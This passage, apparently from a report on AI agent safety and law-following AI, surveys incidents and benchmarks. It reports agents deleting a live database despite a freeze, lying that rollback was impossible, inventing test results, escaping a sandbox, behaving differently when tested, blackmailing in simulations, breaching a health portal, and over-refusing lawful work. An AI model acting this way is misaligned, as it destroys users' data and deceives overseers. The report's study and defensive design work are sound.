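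These percentages describe reported cases, so they don't measure how often agents destroy things. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in ten seconds, which probably inflates the share of permanent losses. But some losses were never discovered, and the agents' own accounts would not have revealed them. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 11 per cent it gave false information, such as invented test results.

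The causes were often mundane. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is also the symbol for that folder on many systems. Another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 38 reports the model ignored an explicit instruction, a problem that a better model might fix. In 28 the software had condensed a long session to make room and dropped the instruction from the text available to the model, so even a better model couldn't have followed it.

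The best-known loss of a live database happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That was a better remedy than a more strongly worded instruction, because an agent can't delete a database it can't access. The case also suggests that people should test recovery options even if an agent says they won't work.

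### Damage alongside finished work

An agent may do what its user asked and damage something else on the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a test of 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised. A program then compares this list with every change the agent made:

collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

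A few bookkeeping changes count as implicitly authorised. The tasks contain four kinds of traps. In one task, for example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two with that subject. In another, the user asks it to move a meeting that has outside guests, who would then receive invitations nobody asked for. In a third, a customer's email has a linked internal ticket, and the agent should answer the email without changing the ticket.

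Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the goal. About half of the violations were visible to people outside the organisation.

However, the 12.8 per cent figure falls to 4.1 per cent without the 45 ambiguous tasks. The correct response in those tasks was to ask, so they had no goal to reach, and the scoring program marked them as successful whatever the agent did. Any guess therefore counted as both a success and a violation. Models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous runs, although their instructions told them to ask, and those runs account for more than half of all violations.

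The rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although their success rates differed by only five percentage points. A company that chose its agent by success rate alone would have picked Gemini 3 Flash, which met the goal most often but made unauthorised changes more than twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these models now have stronger successors. SABENCH also doesn't measure severity, so an extra comment on a ticket counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

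*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on coding tasks. In one task the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another, and the result must stay correct if the script is run twice. An agent can ensure this by emptying the source file after copying it, which passes the task's test but destroys a file that the user never asked it to change. On average the agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing such harm. The best agent completed less than 45 per cent without causing it.

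Chen and colleagues altered ordinary tasks step by step until an agent did damage while completing one, then kept the 150 best examples out of 1,046. Since every task was chosen because a weaker agent had already failed on it, the result doesn't show that agents cause harm in most coding jobs. But stronger models often did damage on the same tasks too, so the company can't expect the next model to solve the problem.

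### OpenAI's rules on scope and side effects

One safeguard is to agree on limits before the agent starts. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, requires a scope of autonomy that the user and the model both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data used), and when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests storing it as a record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on each tool, and further details in plain words.

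Every scope needs a shutdown timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Whatever the scope, the model needs explicit authorisation to acquire resources or start further agents, and those agents must work within the same limits. If exceeding the scope seems to be in the user's interest, the model still may not do so and must ask for a wider one.

Under a related rule on side effects within the scope, the model should choose the least disruptive way to reach the goal and prefer steps it can undo on its own. Before an irreversible step, OpenAI suggests making a backup, doing a dry run and recording how to repair the damage if something goes wrong. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead.

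OpenAI added both rules in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to either in later updates. It is less clear how well OpenAI's models follow the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the models on 596 short prompts covering the Spec. Overall compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. But the prompts involve only text. OpenAI tests agents' behaviour internally, and the published results contain no separate figure for scope or side effects. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent with a company card will stay within its budget.

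A written scope is still useful, because a separate program can compare each action with it. An action such as emailing a customer list to an outside address may be harmless for one company and ruinous for another. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a safety filter that caught all 176 harmful requests in a benchmark of mostly criminal tasks, but only 4 of 27 attacks in another benchmark, where hidden instructions turned the agent against its own user. Many of the filter's rules didn't fit the tools involved, and it had no record of what the user had asked for. A payment to an attacker looks normal unless the filter can check whom the user wanted to pay.

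### Permissions and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, the company gives the agent's account only the access its task requires. If the scheduling agent only has to read customers' addresses, its account shouldn't be able to change or delete them. The database then rejects any delete command from the agent, however it is phrased.

Limiting an agent's access is difficult because somebody has to know in advance what the task requires. Coding agents, for example, often have legitimate reasons to open files outside their project. When access is too narrow, jobs fail halfway, and an irritated administrator may then grant far more access than the job needed. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the user adjust the access rules as the agent works instead of writing a complete policy beforehand.

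Engineers should also enforce limits at the point where an action takes effect. Many agent programs instead scan the text of each command for forbidden words. A filter that blocks "rm", a common command for deleting files, doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. Filters of this kind failed in 52 of the 290 reports.

A sandbox confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, which limits how far damage can spread. The agent can still delete anything inside the sandbox, and it can leak the company's passwords if the sandbox shares them. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running tests. When a command fails for this reason, several agent programs offer to repeat it outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people switch the sandbox off. Some sandboxes are also insecure. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from one and got into Hugging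 Face's systems.

### When people approve everything

Asking a person to approve each risky step only helps if the person reads the requests. Suppose the agent asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. A clerk who takes 30 seconds to check each one will spend half an hour a day on them and see a harmful request about every eighth working day. After a week of clicking "yes" to harmless requests, the clerk may well approve the harmful one too. Zhong and colleagues report that users often approve everything blindly or turn on "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks. OpenAI also warns in the Spec that trivial confirmations can train users to accept all of them.

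If the company asks the clerk to approve only irreversible actions, the 60 requests might fall to three, and the clerk would have ten minutes for each in the same half hour. The clerk also needs to see an action's effects, not just the command. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary command to build a program runs a malicious component that reads the user's login key and changes system settings. The approval prompt would show only the harmless-looking command, so even an attentive user would approve it.

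### Undo and recovery

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes most of an agent's mistakes reversible. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and undo it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99 per cent) and interrupted the user less.

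Snapshots take up storage, and somebody still has to review the staged changes. A reviewer who accepts 300 changes at a glance is still approving them blindly, only at the end of the job instead of during it. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email, leaking a password or dropping a parcel from a drone. For these, the company needs either a delay before the action, such as holding outgoing emails for five minutes, or a person's approval.

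When prevention fails, the agent may have to choose among several repairs. Suppose it has blanked out 300 addresses. Restoring last night's backup would bring them back but erase today's orders, while copying only the addresses would keep the orders. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans and found that people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But agreement between two raters was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the company should settle its own priorities before an incident.

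Li and colleagues trained a model on these preferences to choose among an agent's proposed plans, and tested it on 50 damaged computer set-ups. Human judges preferred the resulting recoveries to the unaided agent's, by a margin equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons. The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm, but most agents in the reported cases carried on without noticing it.

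### Rate and spending limits

A rate limit caps the damage from mistakes that nothing else catches. If the database lets the agent remove 200 customer records a day, a faulty loop running overnight destroys 200 records instead of 40,000. The limit has to cover the total, because an agent with a cap of €50 per purchase could still make a hundred purchases. The agent also has to share the limit with any helpers it starts. If it can start five helpers and each has its own allowance of 200 records, the real limit is 1,200.

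These limits delay large but legitimate jobs, and a time limit can expire in the middle of a job. If an agent's permission to schedule drone flights runs out while ten drones are in the air, the drones still have to land. When the permission expires, the system should therefore block new flights and transfer those under way to a dispatcher.

### A sample scope for the scheduling agent

The scope below uses OpenAI's suggested fields, with invented figures. Wherever possible, something other than the agent enforces the limit.

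| Field | Setting | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Read orders and routes; change delivery times; move customer records to a holding area | Permissions on the agent's account |
| Constraints on tools | At most 200 customer records moved a day; no permanent deletion; no emails except delivery notices | Database and mail server |
| Maximum cost | €50 per purchase and €300 a day, including any helper agents | Payment account |
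| Latest time | Noon each day, when a manager is there to renew it | Login that expires |
| When to ask | Unclear targets; anything outside this scope; anything irreversible | The agent's instructions, backed by the limits above |

The operations manager asks the agent to clear out inactive customers because the route planner has become slow. The manager doesn't define "inactive". About 3,100 customers have ordered nothing for a year, and 900 of them have ordered nothing for two years. The agent asks which group the manager means and adds that the planner could skip these customers instead, a settings change that anyone can reverse. The manager agrees but also wants the 900 records deleted because the company no longer has a reason to keep them.

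The agent asks a technician to test the backup and then tries the job on a copy of the database. The trial shows that 140 of the customers have invoices that tax law requires the company to keep, and 12 are owed refunds. It also shows that removing a record triggers an email telling the customer that the account is closed. The agent isn't authorized to send such emails, so it can't proceed yet. It reports the problem and proposes to leave out the 152 customers, while the technician switches off the automatic email for the rest.

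The manager now gets one request to approve the whole job. It lists the 748 remaining records, the reason for each exclusion and the last date for undoing the change. The manager approves it and wants the job finished that afternoon, but the agent is limited to 200 records a day, so it will take four days. The agent can't raise its own limit. Another manager could, but nothing depends on finishing by Thursday, so the limit stays in place.

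On the second day a customer phones to ask why she can't log in. She hasn't ordered for two years but has just booked a delivery for next month, which the definition of "inactive" didn't allow for. Staff restore her record from the holding area, pause the job and find six more customers with future bookings. After 14 days a separate program that the agent can't access permanently deletes the records still in the holding area. The company chose 14 days so it could use the same procedure when customers ask it to erase their data, and still meet the GDPR's one-month limit.

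## Getting general-purpose agents to obey the law

The scheduling agent's scope works because its job is narrow. Suppose the delivery company gives a second agent a browser, an email account, a phone line and a small budget, and tells it to raise sales by 10%. The sales agent could copy prices from a competitor's website, email former customers who have opted out of marketing, post invented reviews, or agree prices with a competitor's agent. The company could ban these tactics, but the agent may find others. *Superintelligence and Law* gives a similar example of a startup whose agents scrape websites, take ideas from patents and write glowing forecasts for investors. Each of these actions may break a different law.

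Some legal scholars propose giving agents one general duty, to obey the law, because nobody can list every rule for an agent that may do almost anything on a computer.

### The case for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals, the people they act for, want them to. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, as they do with traffic rules. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments as written, look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

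The main analogy is with human agents. If a sales manager orders an employee to forge reviews, the employee has no duty to obey, because agency law (the law on acting for somebody else) requires obedience only to lawful instructions. An employee who forges them anyway is personally liable despite the order. The law can let people delegate so freely partly because it also binds the people they delegate to. An AI agent has no legal duty of its own to obey the law, and it doesn't fear a fine or prison.

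O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal to its principal and indifferent to the law an "AI henchman". A henchman has the same fault as a van that treats parking fines as fees, because it breaks the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. Suppose that emailing customers who opted out would bring in €3,000, with a 5 per cent chance of a €20,000 fine. The expected fine is €1,000, so a henchman sends the emails. If the chance of a fine rises to 20 per cent, the expected fine is €4,000 and the henchman doesn't send them. A law-following agent doesn't send them in either case.

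Making principals pay for what their agents do would deter some lawbreaking, and O'Keefe and colleagues support it. But investigators may not detect an agent's offence or be able to trace it, a small firm may have no money to pay, and governments are often immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it where the stakes are high.

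O'Keefe had published an earlier version of the proposal in 2022. One objection in the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1* was that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. But it will do so only if the person it serves wants to obey that law, and an agent that faithfully serves a fraudster will help with the fraud. Developers could instead give the agent moral values they choose themselves, but O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law because legislatures and courts decide what it says, and courts can settle disputes about it.

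O'Keefe and colleagues care most about agents obeying constitutional law, core criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure about other settings. They give jaywalking laws as an example of laws that matter much less. Their argument therefore gives only modest support to requiring agents to obey noise ordinances or parking rules, although a company may still want that requirement.

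### Duties without rights

Existing law binds the delivery company and its staff, not the sales agent. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the agent a "legal actor", something that has legal duties but need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have rights but few duties. One objection is that an agent is a tool, and after a stabbing we blame the stabber, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

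Their example of an AI prison warden shows what could go wrong without such duties. If a human warden punishes a prisoner by having his medicine withheld, and this permanently damages his eyesight, the prisoner can sue the warden under American civil rights law. If an AI agent runs the prison and deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, there may be nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the staff didn't know and the state may be immune.

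In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds that the law already places duties on some bodies that aren't legal persons. In Spain, a community of flat owners isn't a legal person, but it has a tax number and can be sued or fined in its own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, work similarly and need a regulator's approval before they start. An AI agent could likewise have its own pool of money for paying fines, and a regulator could suspend it. But if the pool holds €10,000 and the agent does €500,000 of damage, the victim will need somebody else to sue for the rest. The agent's duties should therefore add to the company's liability rather than replace it.

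In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues show that designers don't have to wait for any of this. They use "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. A designer can design the sales agent to follow the rules that would bind a human in its position, whether or not those rules legally apply to it.

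Many offences also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for instance, usually requires the speaker to know that a statement is false, and people disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer intent from an agent's instructions and recorded reasoning. They note that designers can often set this question aside. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property will not commit that kind of fraud, whatever its state of mind. This standard is stricter than the law because it also forbids honest mistakes, but it is much easier to test.

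### Whose law, and which laws

It is usually obvious which country's law applies to a pavement robot, but less obvious for a sales agent that works for a French company, runs on a server in Ireland and emails a customer in Switzerland. Kolt and colleagues list options including the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They suggest giving the agent location data and an up-to-date database of local law.

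When countries' laws differ, a cautious agent could obey the strictest. That works for prohibitions, but not when one country requires the company to keep a record that another requires it to delete. The company's lawyers should settle such conflicts before the agent encounters them, at least for the countries where the company has customers.

Some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that an aligned system must not obey laws that support genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. An agent that chose for itself which laws to obey would weaken the rule that the law applies equally to everyone. Tying agents to international human rights law is one possible answer, though countries disagree about that law too.

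O'Keefe and colleagues concede that under an authoritarian government, a law-following agent could become a tool of repression. The danger depends partly on how designers word the agent's duty to obey the law. An agent that must carry out every legal duty will inform on dissidents if the law requires it. An agent that must only avoid breaking the law while working for its principal won't inform on them unprompted, but it will still refuse to print a dissident's illegal leaflet.

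Trivial offences are at the other extreme. Legislators often write laws expecting the police to enforce them only some of the time, and legal systems excuse many minor breaches. Kolt and colleagues therefore doubt that perfect compliance is always desirable, for example when a driver is speeding to a hospital. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risks, but do not say how many.

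The company should judge whether a breach of the law is trivial by the total across its fleet, as it does with noise. If 200 robots each block a dropped kerb ten times a day, they create 2,000 blockages a day that wheelchair users in the town might meet.

### Unsettled law and excessive refusal

An agent may know which law applies but not what that law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways it could decide. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but this might lead it to conclusions that no lawyer shares. Or it could predict what a court would decide, which ties it to an accepted authority. The prediction must leave out improper influences, such as the chance that the judge takes bribes or that the agent could hide the evidence. Prediction is also of little use for rules that never reach a court.

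An honest prediction of whether an action is legal will often be a probability. In the dispute over Waymo's charging lots, a trial judge held that noise below the decibel limit could still be a nuisance, and the appeal is undecided. An agent planning night-time charging there could reasonably estimate a 30 to 70 per cent chance that it is unlawful. Somebody has to decide how likely a violation must be before the agent refuses.

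If that threshold is too low, the agent will refuse much lawful work. Suppose the sales agent considers 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unlawful. Its legal check blocks nine of the 10, but also 1 per cent of the lawful actions, or about 100, so 11 out of 12 refusals are mistakes. Staff who see this every day will soon look for a way to switch the check off.

The company could send flagged actions to a slower, more accurate second check, and reserve outright refusal for serious offences. It should also measure both how often the model refuses lawful requests and how often it accepts unlawful ones, as Hernandez Delgado's proposed benchmark does. If it measured only the second, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

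### Letter and spirit

The company's permit allows at most 40 drone flights over a street between 22:00 and 06:00. An agent that follows only the letter of this rule could move another 60 flights to the half-hour before 22:00, which would comply with the permit but make the evening worse for everyone on the street. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to look hard for gaps like this, because they can pursue their goals only by legal means.

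Hernandez Delgado sees a dilemma in asking agents to obey the law. An agent that follows the letter of the law will defeat its purpose, but to follow the spirit it must work out what the law is for, which takes moral and social judgment. Yet the law was attractive because it seemed to avoid arguments about whose values an AI should have.

Kolt and colleagues also distinguish letter from spirit, but think that law has tools for this problem. Courts reject absurd readings and interpret a rule in light of its purpose, and professional codes forbid lawyers from bringing frivolous claims. Developers could train agents in the same methods. This would answer part of the dilemma well. An agent needs some judgment, but not a complete theory of ethics, to recognise that a limit on night flights protects people's sleep, and the council can correct the agent if it gets this wrong. The methods help less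 where people disagree about a rule's purpose, as they often do with tax reliefs. There, the company could require the agent to tell a manager whenever a plan depends on a gap in a rule.

### Laws written for people

An agent that obeys laws written for people may still cause harms that depend on a machine's speed, such as the price rises that algorithms produced in Germany's fuel market.

Courts are also slow, and an agent could run thousands of email campaigns before a judge has ruled on one. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. A program would check each action against machine-readable legal terms as the agent works, and the agent's authority could be revoked at once. The register would help a victim find out whom to sue. It would do less about unregistered agents, and Blycha and colleagues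 list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that obeying human law might also slow agents down, giving people time to monitor them and intervene. If the company needs a council officer's signature for each new drone route, for instance, its agent can't open 500 routes overnight.

If every agent obeys the courts, one judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of millions of agents the same day, whereas people and firms would respond slowly and unevenly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges, drawn at random from around the country, could hear cases with such wide effects first.

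These questions are still open. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars and isn't meant to state a consensus.

### Agents that comply only when watched

All of this assumes that developers can make an agent obey the law reliably. Hernandez Delgado doubts this and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests but stops once oversight weakens.

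Two sets of experiments support the worry. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models and found that five responded differently to harmful requests depending on whether they appeared to be in a test or in real use. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models into simulated companies and either threatened to replace them or gave them a goal that conflicted with their employer's. Models from every developer tested did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets. Explicit instructions not to do these things reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

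The situations were contrived and the models are now old, so the results don't show how often a current agent would break the law at work. But they do undermine the idea that law is easier to instil than other standards. The prohibitions were clear and there was no dispute about whose values they expressed, yet the models sometimes violated them. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that agents won't follow the law by default, and that current training methods can't guarantee that they will.

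Hernandez Delgado therefore wants developers to retest agents whenever their tools or surroundings change, monitor them in use and keep the power to restrict them. Another suggestion, largely untested, is to train models on many more examples of law-abiding AI, so that lawful conduct becomes part of how a model represents itself. Monitoring is easier to defend, since legal systems don't assume that citizens will always obey the law either.

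Agents have already caused breaches outside simulations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have set out their own positions on how much an agent should rely on rules. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic drew some of the principles in its first constitution for Claude from legal texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version, published in January 2026, doesn't incorporate such texts.

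The revised constitution relies mainly on Claude's judgment. Claude is supposed to weigh an action's benefits against its possible harms to third parties, non-human beings and the world, taking into account how likely, severe, widespread and reversible each harm is. Respect for the rule of law is one of the values it should weigh. Only the short list of hard constraints is exempt from weighing.

Anthropic made this choice because rules can't anticipate every situation and can defeat their purpose when followed rigidly, though it accepts that they are more predictable and transparent, and harder to argue a model out of. It also worries that training a model on a rigid rule could teach it unintended lessons. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. Anthropic also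 wants the model's conscience to be a backstop in case the law permits something terrible.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts more weight on obedience. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

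The two approaches have different strengths. Suppose the sales agent can reach its target only by emailing people who opted out. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent misses the target. Claude should normally do the same, because the emails are unlawful and would annoy a lot of people, but it decides by weighing these considerations, so a manager with a plausible story about an emergency might persuade it to send them. Now suppose an agent notices that a new drone route crosses a colony of terns that isn't on any map of protected sites. A ban on working around rules doesn't help, because no rule covers the colony, but a model that weighs harm to non-human beings has a reason to stop and ask.

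A company could combine firm obedience where a rule exists with judgment where none does. It would also have to accept some missed targets and not choose its agents by success rate alone. Nobody knows yet how well Microsoft's approach works, because the company has not used the draft in training. It plans to revise the draft and use it to guide development from 2027.

### Tests of lawbreaking in pursuit of a goal

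Models do well when a request is obviously illegal. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts.

The sales agent is unlikely to receive an order like that. It is more likely to have a lawful goal and find that the easiest way to reach it is illegal. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) point out that most safety tests check whether agents refuse explicitly harmful instructions or follow procedures. Their own test puts agents under pressure to perform. *EU-Agent-Bench* likewise starts from innocent requests that could lead an agent to act unlawfully, in areas such as data protection and discrimination.

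The largest published results of this kind come from LARA, a test by the Aithos Foundation, an organization that studies how AI systems make decisions. Aithos's *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026) covers 12 leading models and ten scenarios, each based on one provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. The agent gets simulated email, calendars and customer records, and a job that it can finish only by breaking the provision. A second AI system plays the user and the office software and keeps pressuring the agent. Three AI judges decide whether the agent complied. People, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts and corrected some.

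Across more than 3,000 runs, the models complied between 7 and 54 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. In one scenario, an agent told to offer every customer an upgrade talks to an elderly woman who is worried by routine messages from a device. Every model tried to sell her an upgrade, and Claude suggested that her daughter might pay. In another, a team leader asks how engaged the staff seem from their messages. Aithos counts making that assessment as inferring emotions at work, which the AI Act bans, and every model did it in every run.

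The verdict on that second scenario is open to dispute. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as faces or voices, but the agent worked from emails and activity records. If the ban doesn't cover written messages, everything the test counted as a failure there was lawful. Unsettled law is therefore a problem for the tests as well as the agents.

LARA also makes compliance unusually difficult. Nobody told the agents to obey the law, and the system pressuring them could read their private reasoning and adapt to it. Aithos says the rates allow comparisons between models but don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The 3,000 runs are also less varied than they might seem. Spread evenly, they come to about 25 repetitions of each scenario for each model, so a single weakness that made a model always fail one scenario would lower its score by ten percentage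 points. Still, 54 per cent is a poor best result, and a real user who wants something illegal may also be persistent.

In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, Aithos told agents to obey the law and concluded that companies can't ensure compliance through instructions alone.

The sales agent might well scrape websites, or copy their content automatically. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt told agents to scrape 1,626 popular websites that explicitly prohibit it. Most agents complied with the prohibition less than 5 per cent of the time. Not every such violation is illegal. Ignoring a site's terms of service may be a breach of contract, but robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid, may not be legally binding.

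Developers can tune a model to do well on any fixed set of scenarios, so *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamic benchmark for groups of agents. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) may have the most useful result for someone writing an agent's instructions. It tested 12 models as company purchasing chatbots and gave them environmental regulations to follow. The chatbots often broke the regulations when doing so saved money or when other people pressed them to. Stating the penalty could make matters worse, because the chatbots then treated a legal obligation as a calculation, and the calculation favoured breaking the law. O'Keefe's henchman reasons the same way, although nobody had designed these chatbots to do so.

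The company should therefore instruct the agent, "Do not email anyone who has opted out," and leave out the size of the fine. The agent may still ignore this instruction, so the mail server should hold the opt-out list and reject any marketing message addressed to someone on it.

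## Avoiding damage that no rule mentions

A pavement robot that drives through a puddle beside a bus queue soaks the people waiting, but breaks no rule in the delivery company's register. Researchers call this a negative side effect, an undesired effect of an agent's actions besides the intended ones. They have looked for general methods to prevent such damage without anyone having to foresee the puddle.

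### Why lists run out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces such damage to the agent's model, its internal description of the world. Designers model what matters to the task and leave out the rest. If a car's model includes roads and travel times but not pedestrians' clothes, the best plan under that model is to drive fast through a puddle, even if this splashes someone.

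Testing finds only some of these omissions, because people use the product in places unlike the test site and object to different things. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. In Florida, another ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that wouldn't move. Engineers later programmed the cars to edge forward to startle the birds.

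The company can likewise add a rule after every incident. That is reasonable for splashes, but someone gets splashed before the rule exists, and a new rule can't restore something irreplaceable.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability and frequency, and by whether they are certain or probable, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they stop it from finishing the task. Designers can fairly easily find side effects that stop the task, because the task fails. A splash during a delivery is harder to find because the delivery succeeds. Even a robot whose camera records the splash may be unable to recognise it as bad.

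### Penalising change

An impact measure penalises the agent for changing the world, whatever the change is:

score = task reward − λ × (deviation from a baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world that designers compare against, such as how things would be if the robot had done nothing. λ is the weight given to any deviation from it.

A simple version penalises the agent if it can no longer return to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty at once, and can then wreck the kitchen at no extra cost. Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every possible state s of the world:

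penalty = average over all s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. It is 1 if the agent is already in the target state, lower if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if getting there is impossible.

Suppose a room has four vases, each intact or broken, which makes 16 possible states. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, breaking one vase puts 8 of the 16 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, a third to 0.875 and the last to 0.94. The penalty is higher for four vases than for one, but each vase adds half as much as the one before, and the owner would probably disagree that each matters half as much. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people.

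### A worked example

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea from states to goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the value the agent could still attain on goal i. The program divides the penalty by the total value the agent could still attain after doing nothing, then multiplies the result by λ.

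Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel across a hotel lobby. If it takes the short route, it knocks over a vase, which the long route goes around. The table treats each route as a single action and uses invented values.

| | Do nothing | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Goal 1: put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Goal 2: water the palm | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
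| Goal 3: return to the charger | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total change in the three goals | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Change divided by 2.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.825 |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase. When λ is between about 0.29 and 6, it takes the long route. When λ is above 6, it stays where it is and the guest gets no parcel.

Both routes bring the robot closer to the palm, and this gain adds to the penalty as much as a loss would. Turner and colleagues counted gains because a robot that disables its own off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder useful changes.

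If the designer had left out the flowers, both routes would have the same penalty and the robot would break the vase. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem of incomplete lists by generating goals at random, giving every possible state of the world a random value. Some valuable states then contain an intact vase, so breaking it affects almost every goal. In their small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

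### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can give a robot strange incentives. Researchers have mainly tried three.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | In the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that others make | A robot blocks a neighbour who is about to prune a hedge |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the good its task did | A robot delivers a parcel, collects its reward and takes the parcel away |
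| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent doesn't prevent delayed damage | A robot leaves a gate open and the dog gets out later |

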